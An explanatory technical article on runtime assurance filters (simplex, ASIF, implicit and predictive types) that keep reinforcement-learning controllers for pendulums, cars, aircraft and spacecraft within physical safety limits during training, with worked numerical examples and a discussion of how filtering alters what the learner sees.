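# Training neural network controllers by reinforcement learning behind a runtime assurance filter

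## What is a runtime assurance filter, and where does it sit in the training loop?

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, a reward function scores the outcomes, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Some trials end in crashes or broken hardware. Hamilton (2022), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a six-legged robot learning to walk. With no limits on what it may try, its legs can cross, catch on each other and pull apart until one or more breaks. Engineers therefore do most of this training in a simulator, where they can simply restart after a leg breaks, and then move the trained controller to the real machine.

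A runtime assurance (RTA) filter sits between a controller and the system it controls. It checks each action before execution, passes safe actions unchanged and replaces the rest. Aircraft already use such filters to guard against unsafe actions by a finished controller or a human pilot. The filter can also be used during training, while a neural network controller is still learning in simulation. Researchers do this partly to prepare for learning on real hardware and partly in the hope that a learner that never crashes will need fewer trials.

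### Reinforcement learning terms

Reinforcement learning researchers call the controller a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. Control engineers call it a neural network controller when the rule is a neural network. An observation is the list of numbers that the network receives at each time step, and a reward is the single number that scores the step. An episode is a run of steps that ends in success, in failure or at a time limit, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

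Many current algorithms train a second network, called the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the expected return from a given state, or from a given action in that state, and the algorithm uses these estimates to adjust the policy. Only the policy network is used after training.

Algorithms also differ in which policies' experience they can learn from. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of controllers with and without filters, using one algorithm from each of the two main families. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is on-policy: it learns from actions the current policy chose, and it keeps each update small so that one bad batch of experience cannot badly damage the controller. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is off-policy: it can also learn from other policies' experience, including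 that of older versions of the policy in training, and it puts extra weight on actions it has seldom tried. This difference matters behind a filter because the filter changes which actions reach the system, and therefore what experience the algorithm can learn from.

### The filter in the loop

In control engineering, a controller sends an input to the plant, the system under control, and the plant's state feeds back to the controller. Reinforcement learning textbooks describe a similar loop between an agent and an environment, but these do not correspond exactly to the controller and the plant. In the version that Hamilton and colleagues use, the agent consists of the neural network and the learning algorithm. The environment contains the plant, an observer that turns the plant's state into an observation, and the reward function. In simulated training, the plant is the code that computes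 the next physical state.

| Control engineering | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Primary controller | Policy, here a neural network |
| Control input | Action |
| Plant | The part of the environment that computes the next state |
| Measurement | Observation |
| Cost to minimise | Reward to maximise |

The filter goes between the network and the plant. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in their tutorial survey *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it as a function that takes the plant's state and the input desired by the primary controller, here the network, and returns the input that the plant actually receives. It is designed to keep the state within the safety constraints and, subject to that, to stay as close as possible to the desired input.

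This description does not depend on how the primary controller works internally, so the controller may be a pilot, a complicated program or a neural network. If the filter's guarantee has been proved, it holds whatever the primary controller does. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers can therefore change the primary controller without verifying the filter again. Using a filter during training depends on this, because the network starts out producing more or less arbitrary actions, the algorithm changes it at every update, and no one could verify each version.

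One time step of the pendulum task from Hamilton and colleagues shows the order of events. A motor has to keep a frictionless pendulum upright, and the safety rule is that it may lean no more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees) from the vertical. Suppose it leans 0.9 radians and is falling further at 1 radian per second. (The starting state is invented; the equations are theirs.)

The observer first converts the state into an observation, here the cosine and sine of the angle and the angular velocity. The network uses this observation to propose a control value between −15 and 15. If it proposes 5, for example, it pushes the pendulum the wrong way. The filter puts the current state and the value 5 into the equations of motion and calculates that the angle would be about 1.02 radians after one time step of 0.05 seconds, which breaks the rule. It therefore replaces the 5 with the output of a simple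 trusted controller, about −9.2, and the plant executes that value. The plant update then gives an angle of 0.91 radians and a speed of 0.2 radians per second, so the pendulum has nearly stopped falling. The reward function starts from 5 and subtracts penalties for angle, speed and control effort, which leaves a little over 4. Finally, the algorithm stores a sample containing the observation, an action, the reward and whatever else it needs for its next update.

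"An action" is deliberately vague, because it is not obvious whether the record should contain the 5 that the network proposed or the −9.2 that the plant executed. A step where the two actions differ counts as an intervention. At every other step, the filter passes the proposal on and the loop is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The filter used the plant's state and a model of its dynamics, neither of which the learner was given. PPO and SAC are model-free, so they learn from samples alone, without the equations of motion. The pendulum's observations still determine its state, since the angle can be recovered from its sine and cosine. In other tasks, the observations omit part of the state. Hamilton describes an aircraft that flies to a waypoint. Its policy does best with the position relative to the waypoint, because a policy trained on global coordinates would transfer badly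 to a new location. If the aircraft also may not cross a geofence, which is a boundary on the map, the safety monitor needs the global position, which is deliberately left out of the policy's input. Hamilton therefore requires that every quantity on which safety depends be measurable, whether or not the policy receives it.

A simulator already has the complete state in memory and the equations it runs on, but on real machines someone has to supply both. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew their controllers on quadrotors that imitated the motion of spacecraft, and measured the quadrotors' state with a motion capture system in the laboratory. They trained their networks without the filter and added it only for the tests. A filter may therefore be present in training, in operation or in both,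 and a result about one arrangement does not automatically apply to the others.

### Admissible states and safe states

Engineers write each safety rule as an inequality, φ(s) ≥ 0, where s is the state. For the pendulum, φ(s) is 1 − |θ|, where θ is the angle from the vertical. For two aircraft in formation, it could be their separation minus 30 metres. The admissible set is the set of states that satisfy every such inequality. A filter that checked only whether the current state is in this set would often act too late.

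Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything. But stopping in two feet would require a deceleration of roughly 167 times gravity, which no brakes can produce, so the collision is already certain.

The safe set excludes such states. It is a subset of the admissible set that is control invariant, meaning that from each of its states, some available action leads to a next state that is also in the safe set. The largest such set is the viability kernel. For the car, with speed v and maximum braking a, the viability kernel consists of the states where the stopping distance, v²/(2a), does not exceed the distance to the wall. Better brakes enlarge the safe set but do not change the admissible set.

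Researchers have applied the same formula to quite different machines. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use it for a ground rover among obstacles. Dunlap and colleagues use a version of it for a spacecraft approaching another, with acceleration limited to 0.078 metres per second squared. When the two hulls are 10 metres apart, the resulting constraint, taken alone, permits an approach speed of about 1.25 metres per second.

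The filter can keep the system safe because the safe set is control invariant. If the system starts in the safe set and the proposed action leads to another safe state, the filter lets the action pass. If it does not, then by definition at least one other action does, and the filter can use that one. The next state is safe either way, and the same argument applies at every later step. The argument fails if the system starts outside the safe set, so Hamilton and colleagues start each pendulum episode well inside the limits, at no more than 0.8 radians and 1 radian per second.

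The argument depends on the words "again lies in the safe set", which are easy to overlook. The definition printed by Hamilton and colleagues is too weak because it requires only that some action lead from each safe state to an *admissible* state. Suppose a car is 10 metres from the wall, moving at 9 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second each second. After one second of full braking it has travelled 8.5 metres and is 1.5 metres from the wall. That state is admissible, so the starting state satisfies the printed definition. But even under full braking the car would travel another 7.5 metres in the next second, so it would hit the wall.

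Hamilton's dissertation, from the same year, repeats the weak formula but gives the correct condition in words beside it. Phan and colleagues give the correct condition in their formula as well. Under their trusted controller, a state in what they call the recoverable region must be followed by another state in that region. The error in the weak formula does not seem to have affected the pendulum experiments, where the filter checks up to 100 steps ahead rather than one.

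### From Simplex to learning controllers

Runtime assurance is much older than deep reinforcement learning. Hobbs and colleagues cite technical reports from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, dated 1995 and 1996, for the Simplex architecture. It pairs an advanced controller that engineers don't fully trust with a simple one that they do, and a decision module switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the original purpose was to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system ran. The concern was ordinary software error, and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the benefit as keeping the plant under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs.

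The best-known filter in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, guards against human failure and has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe this incident and list the designers' priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Avoiding interference ranked above preventing collisions because pilots could switch the system off, and one pilot said that a single false alarm would probably lead them to do so. The designers therefore set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained for a recovery, a figure they took from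 flight tests of when pilots themselves would have pulled up.

Neural networks suit the role of the untrusted controller because engineers can seldom prove much about them. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) used runtime checks to keep groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands. Phan and colleagues objected that, in the classical design, the trusted controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over, and nothing corrects the mistake that caused the switch. In their version, the network keeps training while the trusted controller drives, using its own rejected actions as examples of what to avoid, and can then take back control.

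A runtime assurance filter adds cost, parts that can fail and further openings for a cyberattack, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against one wherever a simple controller would do the job or the primary controller can be exhaustively verified. They recommend considering one where the system is critical, only a complex or neural controller can perform the task, and conventional methods cannot certify that controller. They say the right way to include a filter in training is still a matter of active research.

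### Two other ways to keep a learner safe

An alternative is to remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so that its choice never needs correcting. Hamilton and colleagues call this preemptive shielding. It is straightforward when there are only a few possible actions, such as left, right and brake. But motor torque is continuous, and the range of safe torques changes with the state, so the shield must recompute that range at each step. The simplest kind of filter has less to do because it checks only the value the network proposes. Hamilton and colleagues chose to study filters because they suit more problems and scale better.

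Researchers use these names inconsistently, so a reader has to check what a given shield does and when it acts. Hobbs and colleagues report that researchers often use "shield" for any RTA mechanism in training, and Phan and colleagues use "preemptive shield" for a device that replaces an action after the network has proposed it.

Constrained reinforcement learning leaves the actions alone and changes the goal. Each step yields a cost dₜ next to the reward rₜ, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then seeks the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

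E[Σ γᵗ dₜ] ≤ K_max,

where K_max is a limit that the designer sets. Researchers call this formulation a constrained Markov decision process.

The limit applies to an average. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and there is no discounting, a limit of 0.01 allows an average of one collision per hundred episodes. The limit also applies to the policy that training is meant to produce, and does little to restrict the trials along the way. Hamilton points out that the learner can still explore unsafe behaviour, which rules the method out for training on real hardware. A filter acts on every step from the first episode onwards, but it requires far more prior knowledge. Its designer must understand the plant well enough to identify in advance the states from which it can still recover, whereas constrained learning needs only a signal that something has gone wrong.

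## How does the filter decide when to intervene and what to do instead?

Filters differ in how they check a proposed action and in what they execute when it fails. An explicit filter checks the action against a formula for the safe set that engineers derived in advance. An implicit filter has no such formula, so it simulates the backup controller forward in time to check whether that controller could still keep the system safe. When the action fails the check, a simplex filter hands control to the backup controller, while an active set-invariance filter (ASIF) executes the action closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy certain constraints.

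Either check can be paired with either response, which gives four types of filter. Hobbs and colleagues give an algorithm for each, and *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) implements all four for the same task.

### Checking against a formula

The explicit simplex filter is the simplest type. Let s be the current state, u_NN the action that the network proposes, u_b(s) the backup controller's action in that state, and F(s, u) the state one time step after action u. The filter executes

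u_act = u_NN if F(s, u_NN) is in S_h, and u_b(s) otherwise,

where S_h is the safe set. In an explicit filter, S_h consists of all states with h(s) ≥ 0. The function h is a safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the car approaching a wall, a suitable margin is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. The filter predicts one step ahead and evaluates h once.

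From every state with h ≥ 0, the backup controller's action must lead to another state with h ≥ 0. Otherwise, the filter might replace one unsafe action with another.

Finding h is difficult for many systems, though for a car it takes only school physics. Engineers often look for a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that falls whenever the backup controller is running. Under that controller, the system cannot leave a region where V is below some fixed level, so any such region that fits inside the admissible set is a safe set. But the region seldom fills the admissible set. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' examples, the position and speed of a mass must both stay between −1 and 1, a square of area 4. Their Lyapunov function yields an ellipse inside the square with an area of about 2.7. Some states in the remaining third are also recoverable, but a filter that uses this h treats that whole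 third as unsafe.

Numerical methods can find larger safe sets, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of state variables. A spacecraft moving in three dimensions has six state variables (three for position and three for velocity), so a grid with 100 points per variable would have a trillion points.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a stricter safety rule. For spacecraft docking, Dunlap and colleagues limit the spacecraft's speed rather than only forbidding collisions. They cap the speed along each axis and limit the approach speed to 0.2 metres per second plus a term proportional to the distance, which allows about 4.3 metres per second at one kilometre. They argue that the thrusters can always slow the spacecraft enough to obey these limits. The admissible set is then already control invariant and can serve as the safe set.

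### Checking by simulation

An implicit filter predicts the state after the proposed action and simulates the backup controller from there for N steps. The action passes if every simulated state is admissible and the last one lies in a backup set, a region where the backup controller is known to be able to keep the system indefinitely. Without the second condition, the check would show only that the system stays admissible for N steps.

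Small backup sets are often easy to find. A ground vehicle can stand still, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear air. Dunlap and colleagues use orbits on which one spacecraft circles the other without burning fuel. A larger backup set allows a shorter simulation.

The pendulum filter of Hamilton and colleagues is an implicit simplex filter. It simulates up to 100 steps (5 seconds) and stops early if the pendulum returns to the range of starting states, which serves as the backup set. The backup torque is −(32/π)θ, limited to between −15 and 15, where θ is the angle. With their constants, a torque u produces an angular acceleration of 15 sin θ + 3u, and each 0.05-second step updates the speed before the angle.

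Suppose the pendulum leans 0.8 radians and is falling further at 2 radians per second, and the network outputs a torque of +5, which pushes it in the direction it is falling. The acceleration is 15 × 0.717 + 15, or about 25.8, so the speed rises to 3.29 and the angle to 0.964. This angle is within the limit of 1 radian, so a filter that checked only the next state would allow the action.

The implicit filter continues the simulation. At 0.964 radians, the backup torque is −9.8, which reduces the speed only to 2.43, and the angle one step later is about 1.09. That exceeds the limit, so the filter blocks the +5 torque and applies −8.1, the backup torque for the current state.

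| Time (seconds) | Angle if +5 goes ahead and the backup follows | Angle if the backup acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 0.964 | 0.866 |
| 0.10 | 1.086 | 0.894 |
| 0.15 | 1.158 | 0.883 |
| 0.20 | 1.175 | 0.834 |

If the backup acts at once, the pendulum turns back near 0.89 radians. The torque of +5 would have been unsafe under any controller, because even the motor's full torque of −15 on the next step would have left the angle at about 1.05 radians.

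The filter also blocks some actions that a better backup controller could have recovered from. If the network proposes no torque from the same starting state, the simulated angle reaches 1.01 after two steps and the filter intervenes. Full torque from the second step onwards would have stopped the pendulum at about 0.97, but the backup controller uses less than two-thirds of the available torque there. The safe set of an implicit filter therefore contains only the states from which its own backup controller can recover. A stronger backup controller would let this filter allow more actions, even with the same check.

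A simulated trajectory also consists of separate points, so a real system could break a rule between them. Hobbs and colleagues consider the approximation good enough for most purposes and suggest smaller steps or a slightly tighter limit where it is not. The problem does not arise in the pendulum simulator because the pendulum advances in the same steps as the check.

### Correcting the action as little as possible

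A simplex filter can execute only the proposed action or the backup action. An ASIF can execute any action in the available range U, and it selects one by solving an optimisation problem at each step:

minimise ‖u − u_NN‖² over all u in U,

subject to ∇h_i(s) · (f(s) + g(s)u) + α h_i(s) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, M.

‖u − u_NN‖² is the squared distance between a candidate action u and the proposed action u_NN, so the filter looks for the closest action that meets the constraints. Each of the M rules has a safety margin, numbered h₁ to h_M. The method assumes that the state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)u, where f(s) is the rate of change without control and g(s) describes the effect of the action. The gradient ∇h_i(s) lists how strongly the margin h_i depends on each state variable. Its product with the state's rate of change is the margin's rate of change, ḣ_i. The designer sets the positive constant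 α.

Each constraint therefore amounts to ḣ ≥ −αh, which control engineers call the barrier condition. The margin h may shrink at a rate of at most α times its current size. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 2 metres may shrink by at most 2 metres per second, a margin of 10 centimetres by at most 10 centimetres per second, and a margin of zero not at all. A margin that starts at h₀ stays at or above h₀e^(−αt) and so never becomes negative. If some available action satisfies the condition in every safe state, h is a control barrier function. Hobbs and colleagues also allow other functions in place of αh, provided they increase with h and are zero when h is zero.

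Once the current state is known, f, g, h and the gradient have fixed numerical values, so the constraints are linear in u. Because the objective is quadratic, this is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. Hamilton and colleagues' version prints the candidate action as u_b, the symbol they also use for the backup action, but an explicit ASIF does not need a backup controller to compute its correction.

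### A car approaching a wall

A braking example shows how the two responses differ at the same margin. A car is 10 metres from a wall, approaching it at 4 metres per second, and can brake or accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. The margin is h = 10 − 4²/2 = 2, so an emergency stop would end 2 metres short of the wall. The network outputs a command to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared.

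Let u be the acceleration towards the wall. The distance shrinks at rate v, and v²/2 grows at rate vu, so the margin changes at the rate

ḣ = −v − vu = −v(1 + u).

With α = 1, the barrier condition is −4(1 + u) ≥ −2, so u ≤ −0.5. The permitted action closest to the proposed +1 is −0.5, so the ASIF brakes at half strength. If the network keeps proposing to accelerate and the filter acts continuously, the braking rises to about 0.78 after one second and 0.89 after two.

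In this example the program always has a solution, because full braking gives ḣ = 0, which satisfies the condition whenever h ≥ 0. Other designs can reach states where no available action meets all the constraints, and this limits their safety guarantee.

Because h includes the speed, its rate of change depends on the action u. If the designer used the distance alone as the margin, its rate of change would be −v, which does not depend on u, so the filter's choice of action could not affect the constraint. Hobbs and colleagues point to extended methods, such as high-order control barrier functions, for margins of this kind.

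A simplex filter with the same margin and steps of 0.1 seconds starts by doing nothing:

| Step | Proposed acceleration | Margin if it goes ahead (metres) | Executed acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.19 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.36 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | −0.49 | −1 |

The filter lets the first two accelerations through and brakes fully at the third step, when the car is moving at 4.2 metres per second at a distance of 9.18 metres. Full braking keeps the margin at 0.36 metres.

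The filter then repeats its check at every step while the network keeps proposing to accelerate. After 25 steps of full braking, the car has slowed to 1.7 metres per second. At that speed, one step of acceleration reduces the margin by only 0.35 metres, so the filter allows it. The car accelerates for a tenth of a second, and then the filter applies full braking again.

This abrupt switching, called chatter, can wear out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. Engineers can reduce it by blending the two actions near the boundary, or by latching the filter so that the backup controller keeps control until some release condition holds. The F-16's collision avoidance system is latched and continues its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The four docking filters of Dunlap and colleagues are unlatched and return control as soon as the primary controller proposes a safe action.

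In this example, the ASIF intervenes earlier than the simplex filter mainly because of the value of α. At 4 metres per second, an ASIF with α = 1 starts to reduce a proposed full acceleration when the car is 16 metres from the wall, while the simplex filter intervenes at 8.81 metres. With α = 10, the ASIF would intervene at 8.8 metres. That is slightly too late for a filter that acts ten times a second, because one more step of acceleration would reduce the 0.8-metre margin by 0.81 metres. A designer who wants late intervention must therefore add a small buffer or choose a slightly lower α. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a choice between gradual responses deep inside the safe set and abrupt ones near its edge.

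### Applying the barrier condition to a simulated trajectory

The implicit ASIF needs no formula for the safe set because it combines the barrier condition with a simulation. It simulates the backup controller from the current state and places a separate barrier condition on each simulated point. At each point, the value of the safety rule φ may shrink no faster than α times that value. A further constraint keeps the end of the trajectory in the backup set.

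To evaluate these constraints, the filter computes the trajectory along with a matrix of sensitivities, which describes how each future point would shift if the current state shifted slightly. This requires a smooth backup controller, so designers have to replace a hard torque limit, like the one in the pendulum's backup, with a rounded one.

For the car, full braking from 4 metres per second takes 4 seconds, so checking every 0.1 seconds gives about 40 constraints. With α = 1, the strictest constraint is for the point about 3.5 seconds ahead and requires braking at 0.54, close to the 0.5 that the explicit ASIF required.

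### Searching for a safe trajectory

The filters so far rely on a fixed backup controller or a fixed formula. A predictive safety filter instead searches at each step for a complete plan that starts as close as possible to the proposed action and ends somewhere safe. In the notation above, it looks for actions u₀, …, u_(N−1) that

minimise ‖u₀ − u_NN‖²,

subject to s_(k+1) = F(s_k, u_k), φ(s_k) ≥ 0, u_k in U, and s_N in the backup set.

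Here s₀ is the current state and s_k is the predicted state after k steps. The filter executes only u₀ and solves the problem again at the next step. The later actions show that a safe continuation exists.

In the braking example, with standstill as the backup set, this filter also passes the first two accelerations, because the car could still stop in time after each. At the third step it brakes at about 0.14, the smallest correction after which full braking still stops the car at the wall. From then on it has to brake fully. It intervenes as late as the simplex filter, but its first correction is much smaller.

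The plan must be long enough for the car to stop. Stopping from 4.2 metres per second takes 42 steps, so the plan at the second step needs 43. With a limit of 20 steps, no plan starting at 4 metres per second could end at standstill, because the brakes can slow the car by only 2 metres per second in that time. The solver would then find no plan, even though the car is safe.

A solver may also fail for other reasons, such as running out of time. If the solver found a plan at the previous step, the filter can follow the rest of that plan into the backup set. Hobbs and colleagues make the same argument for implicit filters in general. The backup controller may then be a complicated, unverified program, provided the filter checks each trajectory the controller suggests and keeps the last one that passed.

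Their spacecraft example is a hybrid of this kind. A 50-kilogram spacecraft with half-newton thrusters must stay out of a square zone around another spacecraft. The filter switches like a simplex filter, but its backup action is the first step of a plan that a solver finds online. The plan must end on an orbit that requires no fuel, and a state counts as safe whenever the solver can find such a plan. The solver must also choose which side of the square to pass on, so the problem is a mixed-integer program, which is generally harder to solve than an ASIF's quadratic program.

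### Learning the safety margin

Engineers can also have a neural network learn the margin from simulated experience. The quantity it learns is a safety value, which is the worst value of φ that the system will meet if the controller does everything it can to avoid trouble:

V(s) = max over controllers of the minimum over time of φ(s_t).

The value V is non-negative exactly in the viability kernel, the set of states from which some controller can keep the system admissible. If φ is the car's distance from the wall, V is the distance left after full braking, which is the margin h from the example.

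The value satisfies the equation

V(s) = min{φ(s), max over u of V(F(s, u))},

because the worst moment either is now or comes later. With few state variables, a computer can solve this equation on a grid. With more, engineers train a network until its outputs approximately satisfy the equation on sampled transitions, usually with a discount factor to make the learning stable. This resembles the training of a critic, except that the network estimates the smallest future margin in place of the sum of future rewards. The filter then passes an action if the learned value of the next state is above some threshold. Otherwise it executes the action with the highest learned value.

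No one has to derive a margin or design a backup controller by hand. But if the network overestimates the value of a state, the filter will pass an action it should have blocked. The proofs for the other filters do not cover this case. The network also needs experience of states where things go wrong, which is easy to collect in a simulator but not on real hardware.

Learning can also be limited to the backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues mention an implicit ASIF that uses a neural network, trained to imitate an optimal controller, as its backup. The filter still tests the network's trajectories by simulation, so safety does not depend on how well the network learned.

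### What each type costs

Dunlap and colleagues measured the computing time of the four basic filter types on their docking task. An aggressive controller that ignored the speed limits steered one spacecraft towards another from almost 10 kilometres away, in one-second steps. The implicit filters looked 5 seconds ahead. The times below are averages over 100 simulations, relative to the explicit simplex filter.

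| Filter type | Relative computing time | What engineers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 1.00 | A formula for the safe set and a matching backup controller |
| Explicit ASIF | 3.25 | A formula for the safe set, its gradient and α |
| Implicit simplex | 11.31 | A backup controller and a backup set |
| Implicit ASIF | 13.33 | A smooth backup controller, a backup set and α |

All four also need a model of the plant. In this test, simulating the trajectory took most of the computing time. Optimisation more than tripled the explicit filter's computing time but added only 18 percent to the implicit filter's. These ratios would change with the length of the simulation, and 5 seconds is short for this task because the thrusters can change the speed along each axis by only about 0.4 metres per second in that time.

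The difference matters in training because the filter runs at every step. Hamilton and colleagues trained each of their docking controllers with PPO for about a million steps. Dunlap and colleagues recommend simplex filters where computing power is limited or a simulation has to run faster than real time, as is the case in most training. They prefer ASIFs, which interfere less with the primary controller, for physical tests and operation.

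They also plotted when each filter intervened. The explicit simplex filter let the spacecraft reach the speed limit and then held it there. Both ASIFs began slowing it earlier and never let it reach the limit. The implicit simplex filter chattered, but this can't be attributed to the implicit check because the two simplex filters had different backup controllers. The explicit filter's backup calculated the thrust that would keep the spacecraft exactly at the limit, while the implicit filter's backup steered towards a parking orbit. In a simpler example, a vehicle moving in a straight line towards an obstacle, Hobbs and colleagues gave both simplex filters the same full-braking backup, and the filters behaved almost identically.

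In that example, all four filters allowed the vehicle to use roughly the same set of states, though the ASIFs were slightly more cautious because of the α term. How much a filter lets the learner explore can be measured by the size of this set and by how easily the learner can reach states near the boundary. In the braking example, the simplex filter let the margin fall from 2 metres to 0.36 in 0.2 seconds. Under the ASIF with α = 1, the same fall would take at least 1.7 seconds, and by then the car would be in a different place and moving more slowly.

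Hamilton and colleagues suggest that this difference affects learning. A simplex filter waits until the last moment to intervene, which they think lets the network collect more varied experience, whereas an ASIF keeps steering it away from the boundary and produces more repetitive samples. They propose this to explain differences they saw in training, but they did not measure the variety of the samples directly. The explanation also may not hold for every ASIF, since a higher α would let the network get closer to the boundary sooner.

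The designer of a simplex filter with several safety rules has to decide which rule takes priority, because a single backup action may satisfy one and break another. In the docking task, Dunlap and colleagues' explicit simplex filter gave the distance-dependent speed limit precedence over the limits on each axis. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. A system with separate backup manoeuvres might avoid the ground first and cross the fence while doing so. An ASIF can put both rules into the same quadratic program and search for an action that satisfies both.

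*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports that filters are difficult to code by hand and often hard to scale or move to another system, especially ASIFs with implicit or high-order barrier functions. The programme's team therefore built a Python framework for constructing filters.

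## What does the learning algorithm see when the filter is part of its environment?

An algorithm such as PPO or SAC proposes an action and receives the next observation and a reward. Engineers can treat everything in between, including the filter and the plant, as the algorithm's environment, so the algorithm needs no information about the type of filter.

### The filtered environment

Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes action a in state s. (This is a different function from the safety rule φ(s), which takes only the state.) Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the plant moves from state s to state s′ under action a, and r(s, a) the reward. The filtered environment then has the transition probabilities and rewards

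P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)),

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

The policy can still propose any action, including unsafe ones, but the consequences are those of the action the filter executes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the filtered environment this way and restricts its states to the largest safe set, which a working filter never lets the system leave.

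In the earlier example of a pendulum leaning 0.9 radians, a proposed torque of +5 leads to 0.91 radians with the filter and 1.02 without it. The 0.91 appears in the learner's data as the effect of +5 in that state.

An unmodified algorithm can learn in the filtered environment because that environment, like the original, is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. A model-free algorithm learns from samples that already include the filter's effect. Oh and colleagues prove that an algorithm that converges on every Markov decision process with fixed dynamics, discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered versions. They also prove that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the best achievable return.

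The competing robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) learn this way. Their policies receive no explicit information about the filters and no extra reward terms for overrides. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) gives a practical reason to train with the filter on. If the filter will also stay on in operation, the algorithm trains on the same system that engineers will later evaluate, so it can learn to account for the overrides.

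### Filters with memory

This reasoning requires the executed action to depend only on the current state and the proposed action. Oh and colleagues therefore assume a filter that does not change over time. Basic simplex filters and ASIFs meet the condition. Implicit filters also meet it, because they simulate the future from each state and keep no record of the past.

A latched filter can respond differently to the same proposal at the same position and speed, depending on whether the latch is on. Suppose a car's backup controller, once it takes over, brakes until the car stops. The car is 10 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, and the network proposes to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. If the latch is off, the filter allows this, because the car needs only 2 metres to stop. If the latch is on, the car brakes. After a tenth of a second, the car's speed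 is 2.1 metres per second in the first case and 1.9 in the second, so position and speed no longer fully describe the state.

The remedy is to add the latch to the state and to the policy's observation, as a number that is 1 when the backup controller is active and 0 otherwise. If the backup controller stays active for a fixed number of steps, the observation should include how many remain. A predictive filter that follows its previous plan when the solver fails has a larger memory, because the executed action then depends on the stored plan.

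If the latch stays hidden, the critic can only learn an average of the two outcomes, weighted by how often the latch was on during training. The weights shift as the policy changes and triggers the filter more or less often. Learning may still succeed, since reinforcement learning often works with incomplete observations, but the convergence proofs for Markov decision processes no longer apply.

Even a filter without memory can appear inconsistent when the policy observes less than the filter does. For example, Hamilton's aircraft policy receives the aircraft's position relative to a waypoint, while the safety monitor uses the global position to enforce a geofence. The same observation and proposed action can lead to an override near the fence but not elsewhere. *Turning Safety into Competence* avoids this problem by giving each policy the same observations as its filter.

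A filter that is still learning causes a different problem, because each change to the filter changes the policy's environment. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a neural network filter alongside the policy. They hold the filter fixed during each policy update and use PPO, which learns only from recent experience. An off-policy algorithm would also reuse old samples, some of them collected with earlier versions of the filter.

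### Action aliasing

A filter turns many proposed actions into the same executed action. Suppose the action is a single number, the largest safe action in the current state is 0.4, and the filter replaces anything larger with 0.4. Proposals of 0.6 and 0.9 then both become 0.4 and earn the same reward, so the data doesn't show that 0.6 was closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

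How much this matters depends on where the best action lies. Suppose that executing action a gives an expected return of −(a − 0.2)², so the best action is 0.2. The slopes below show how the return changes as the proposed action increases. A negative slope leads the algorithm to lower its proposal.

| Proposed action | Executed action | Return with filter | Slope without filter | Slope with filter |
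|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.01 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.04 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.04 | −1.4 | 0 |

A policy that always proposes 0.9 has no reward gradient to follow, so it stays there, and the filter keeps sending the plant 0.4 when 0.2 would be better. If the best action without a filter were 0.7, the best safe action would be 0.4, and a policy stuck at 0.9 would lose no reward as long as the filter stayed on.

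Policies that choose actions randomly around a mean still receive some information. With a standard deviation of 0.3, about 5 percent of proposals fall below 0.4 when the mean is 0.9, and about 25 percent do when the mean is 0.6. The learner has to compare these samples with the rest to discover that lower actions are better, so it learns most slowly when its proposals are furthest from being safe.

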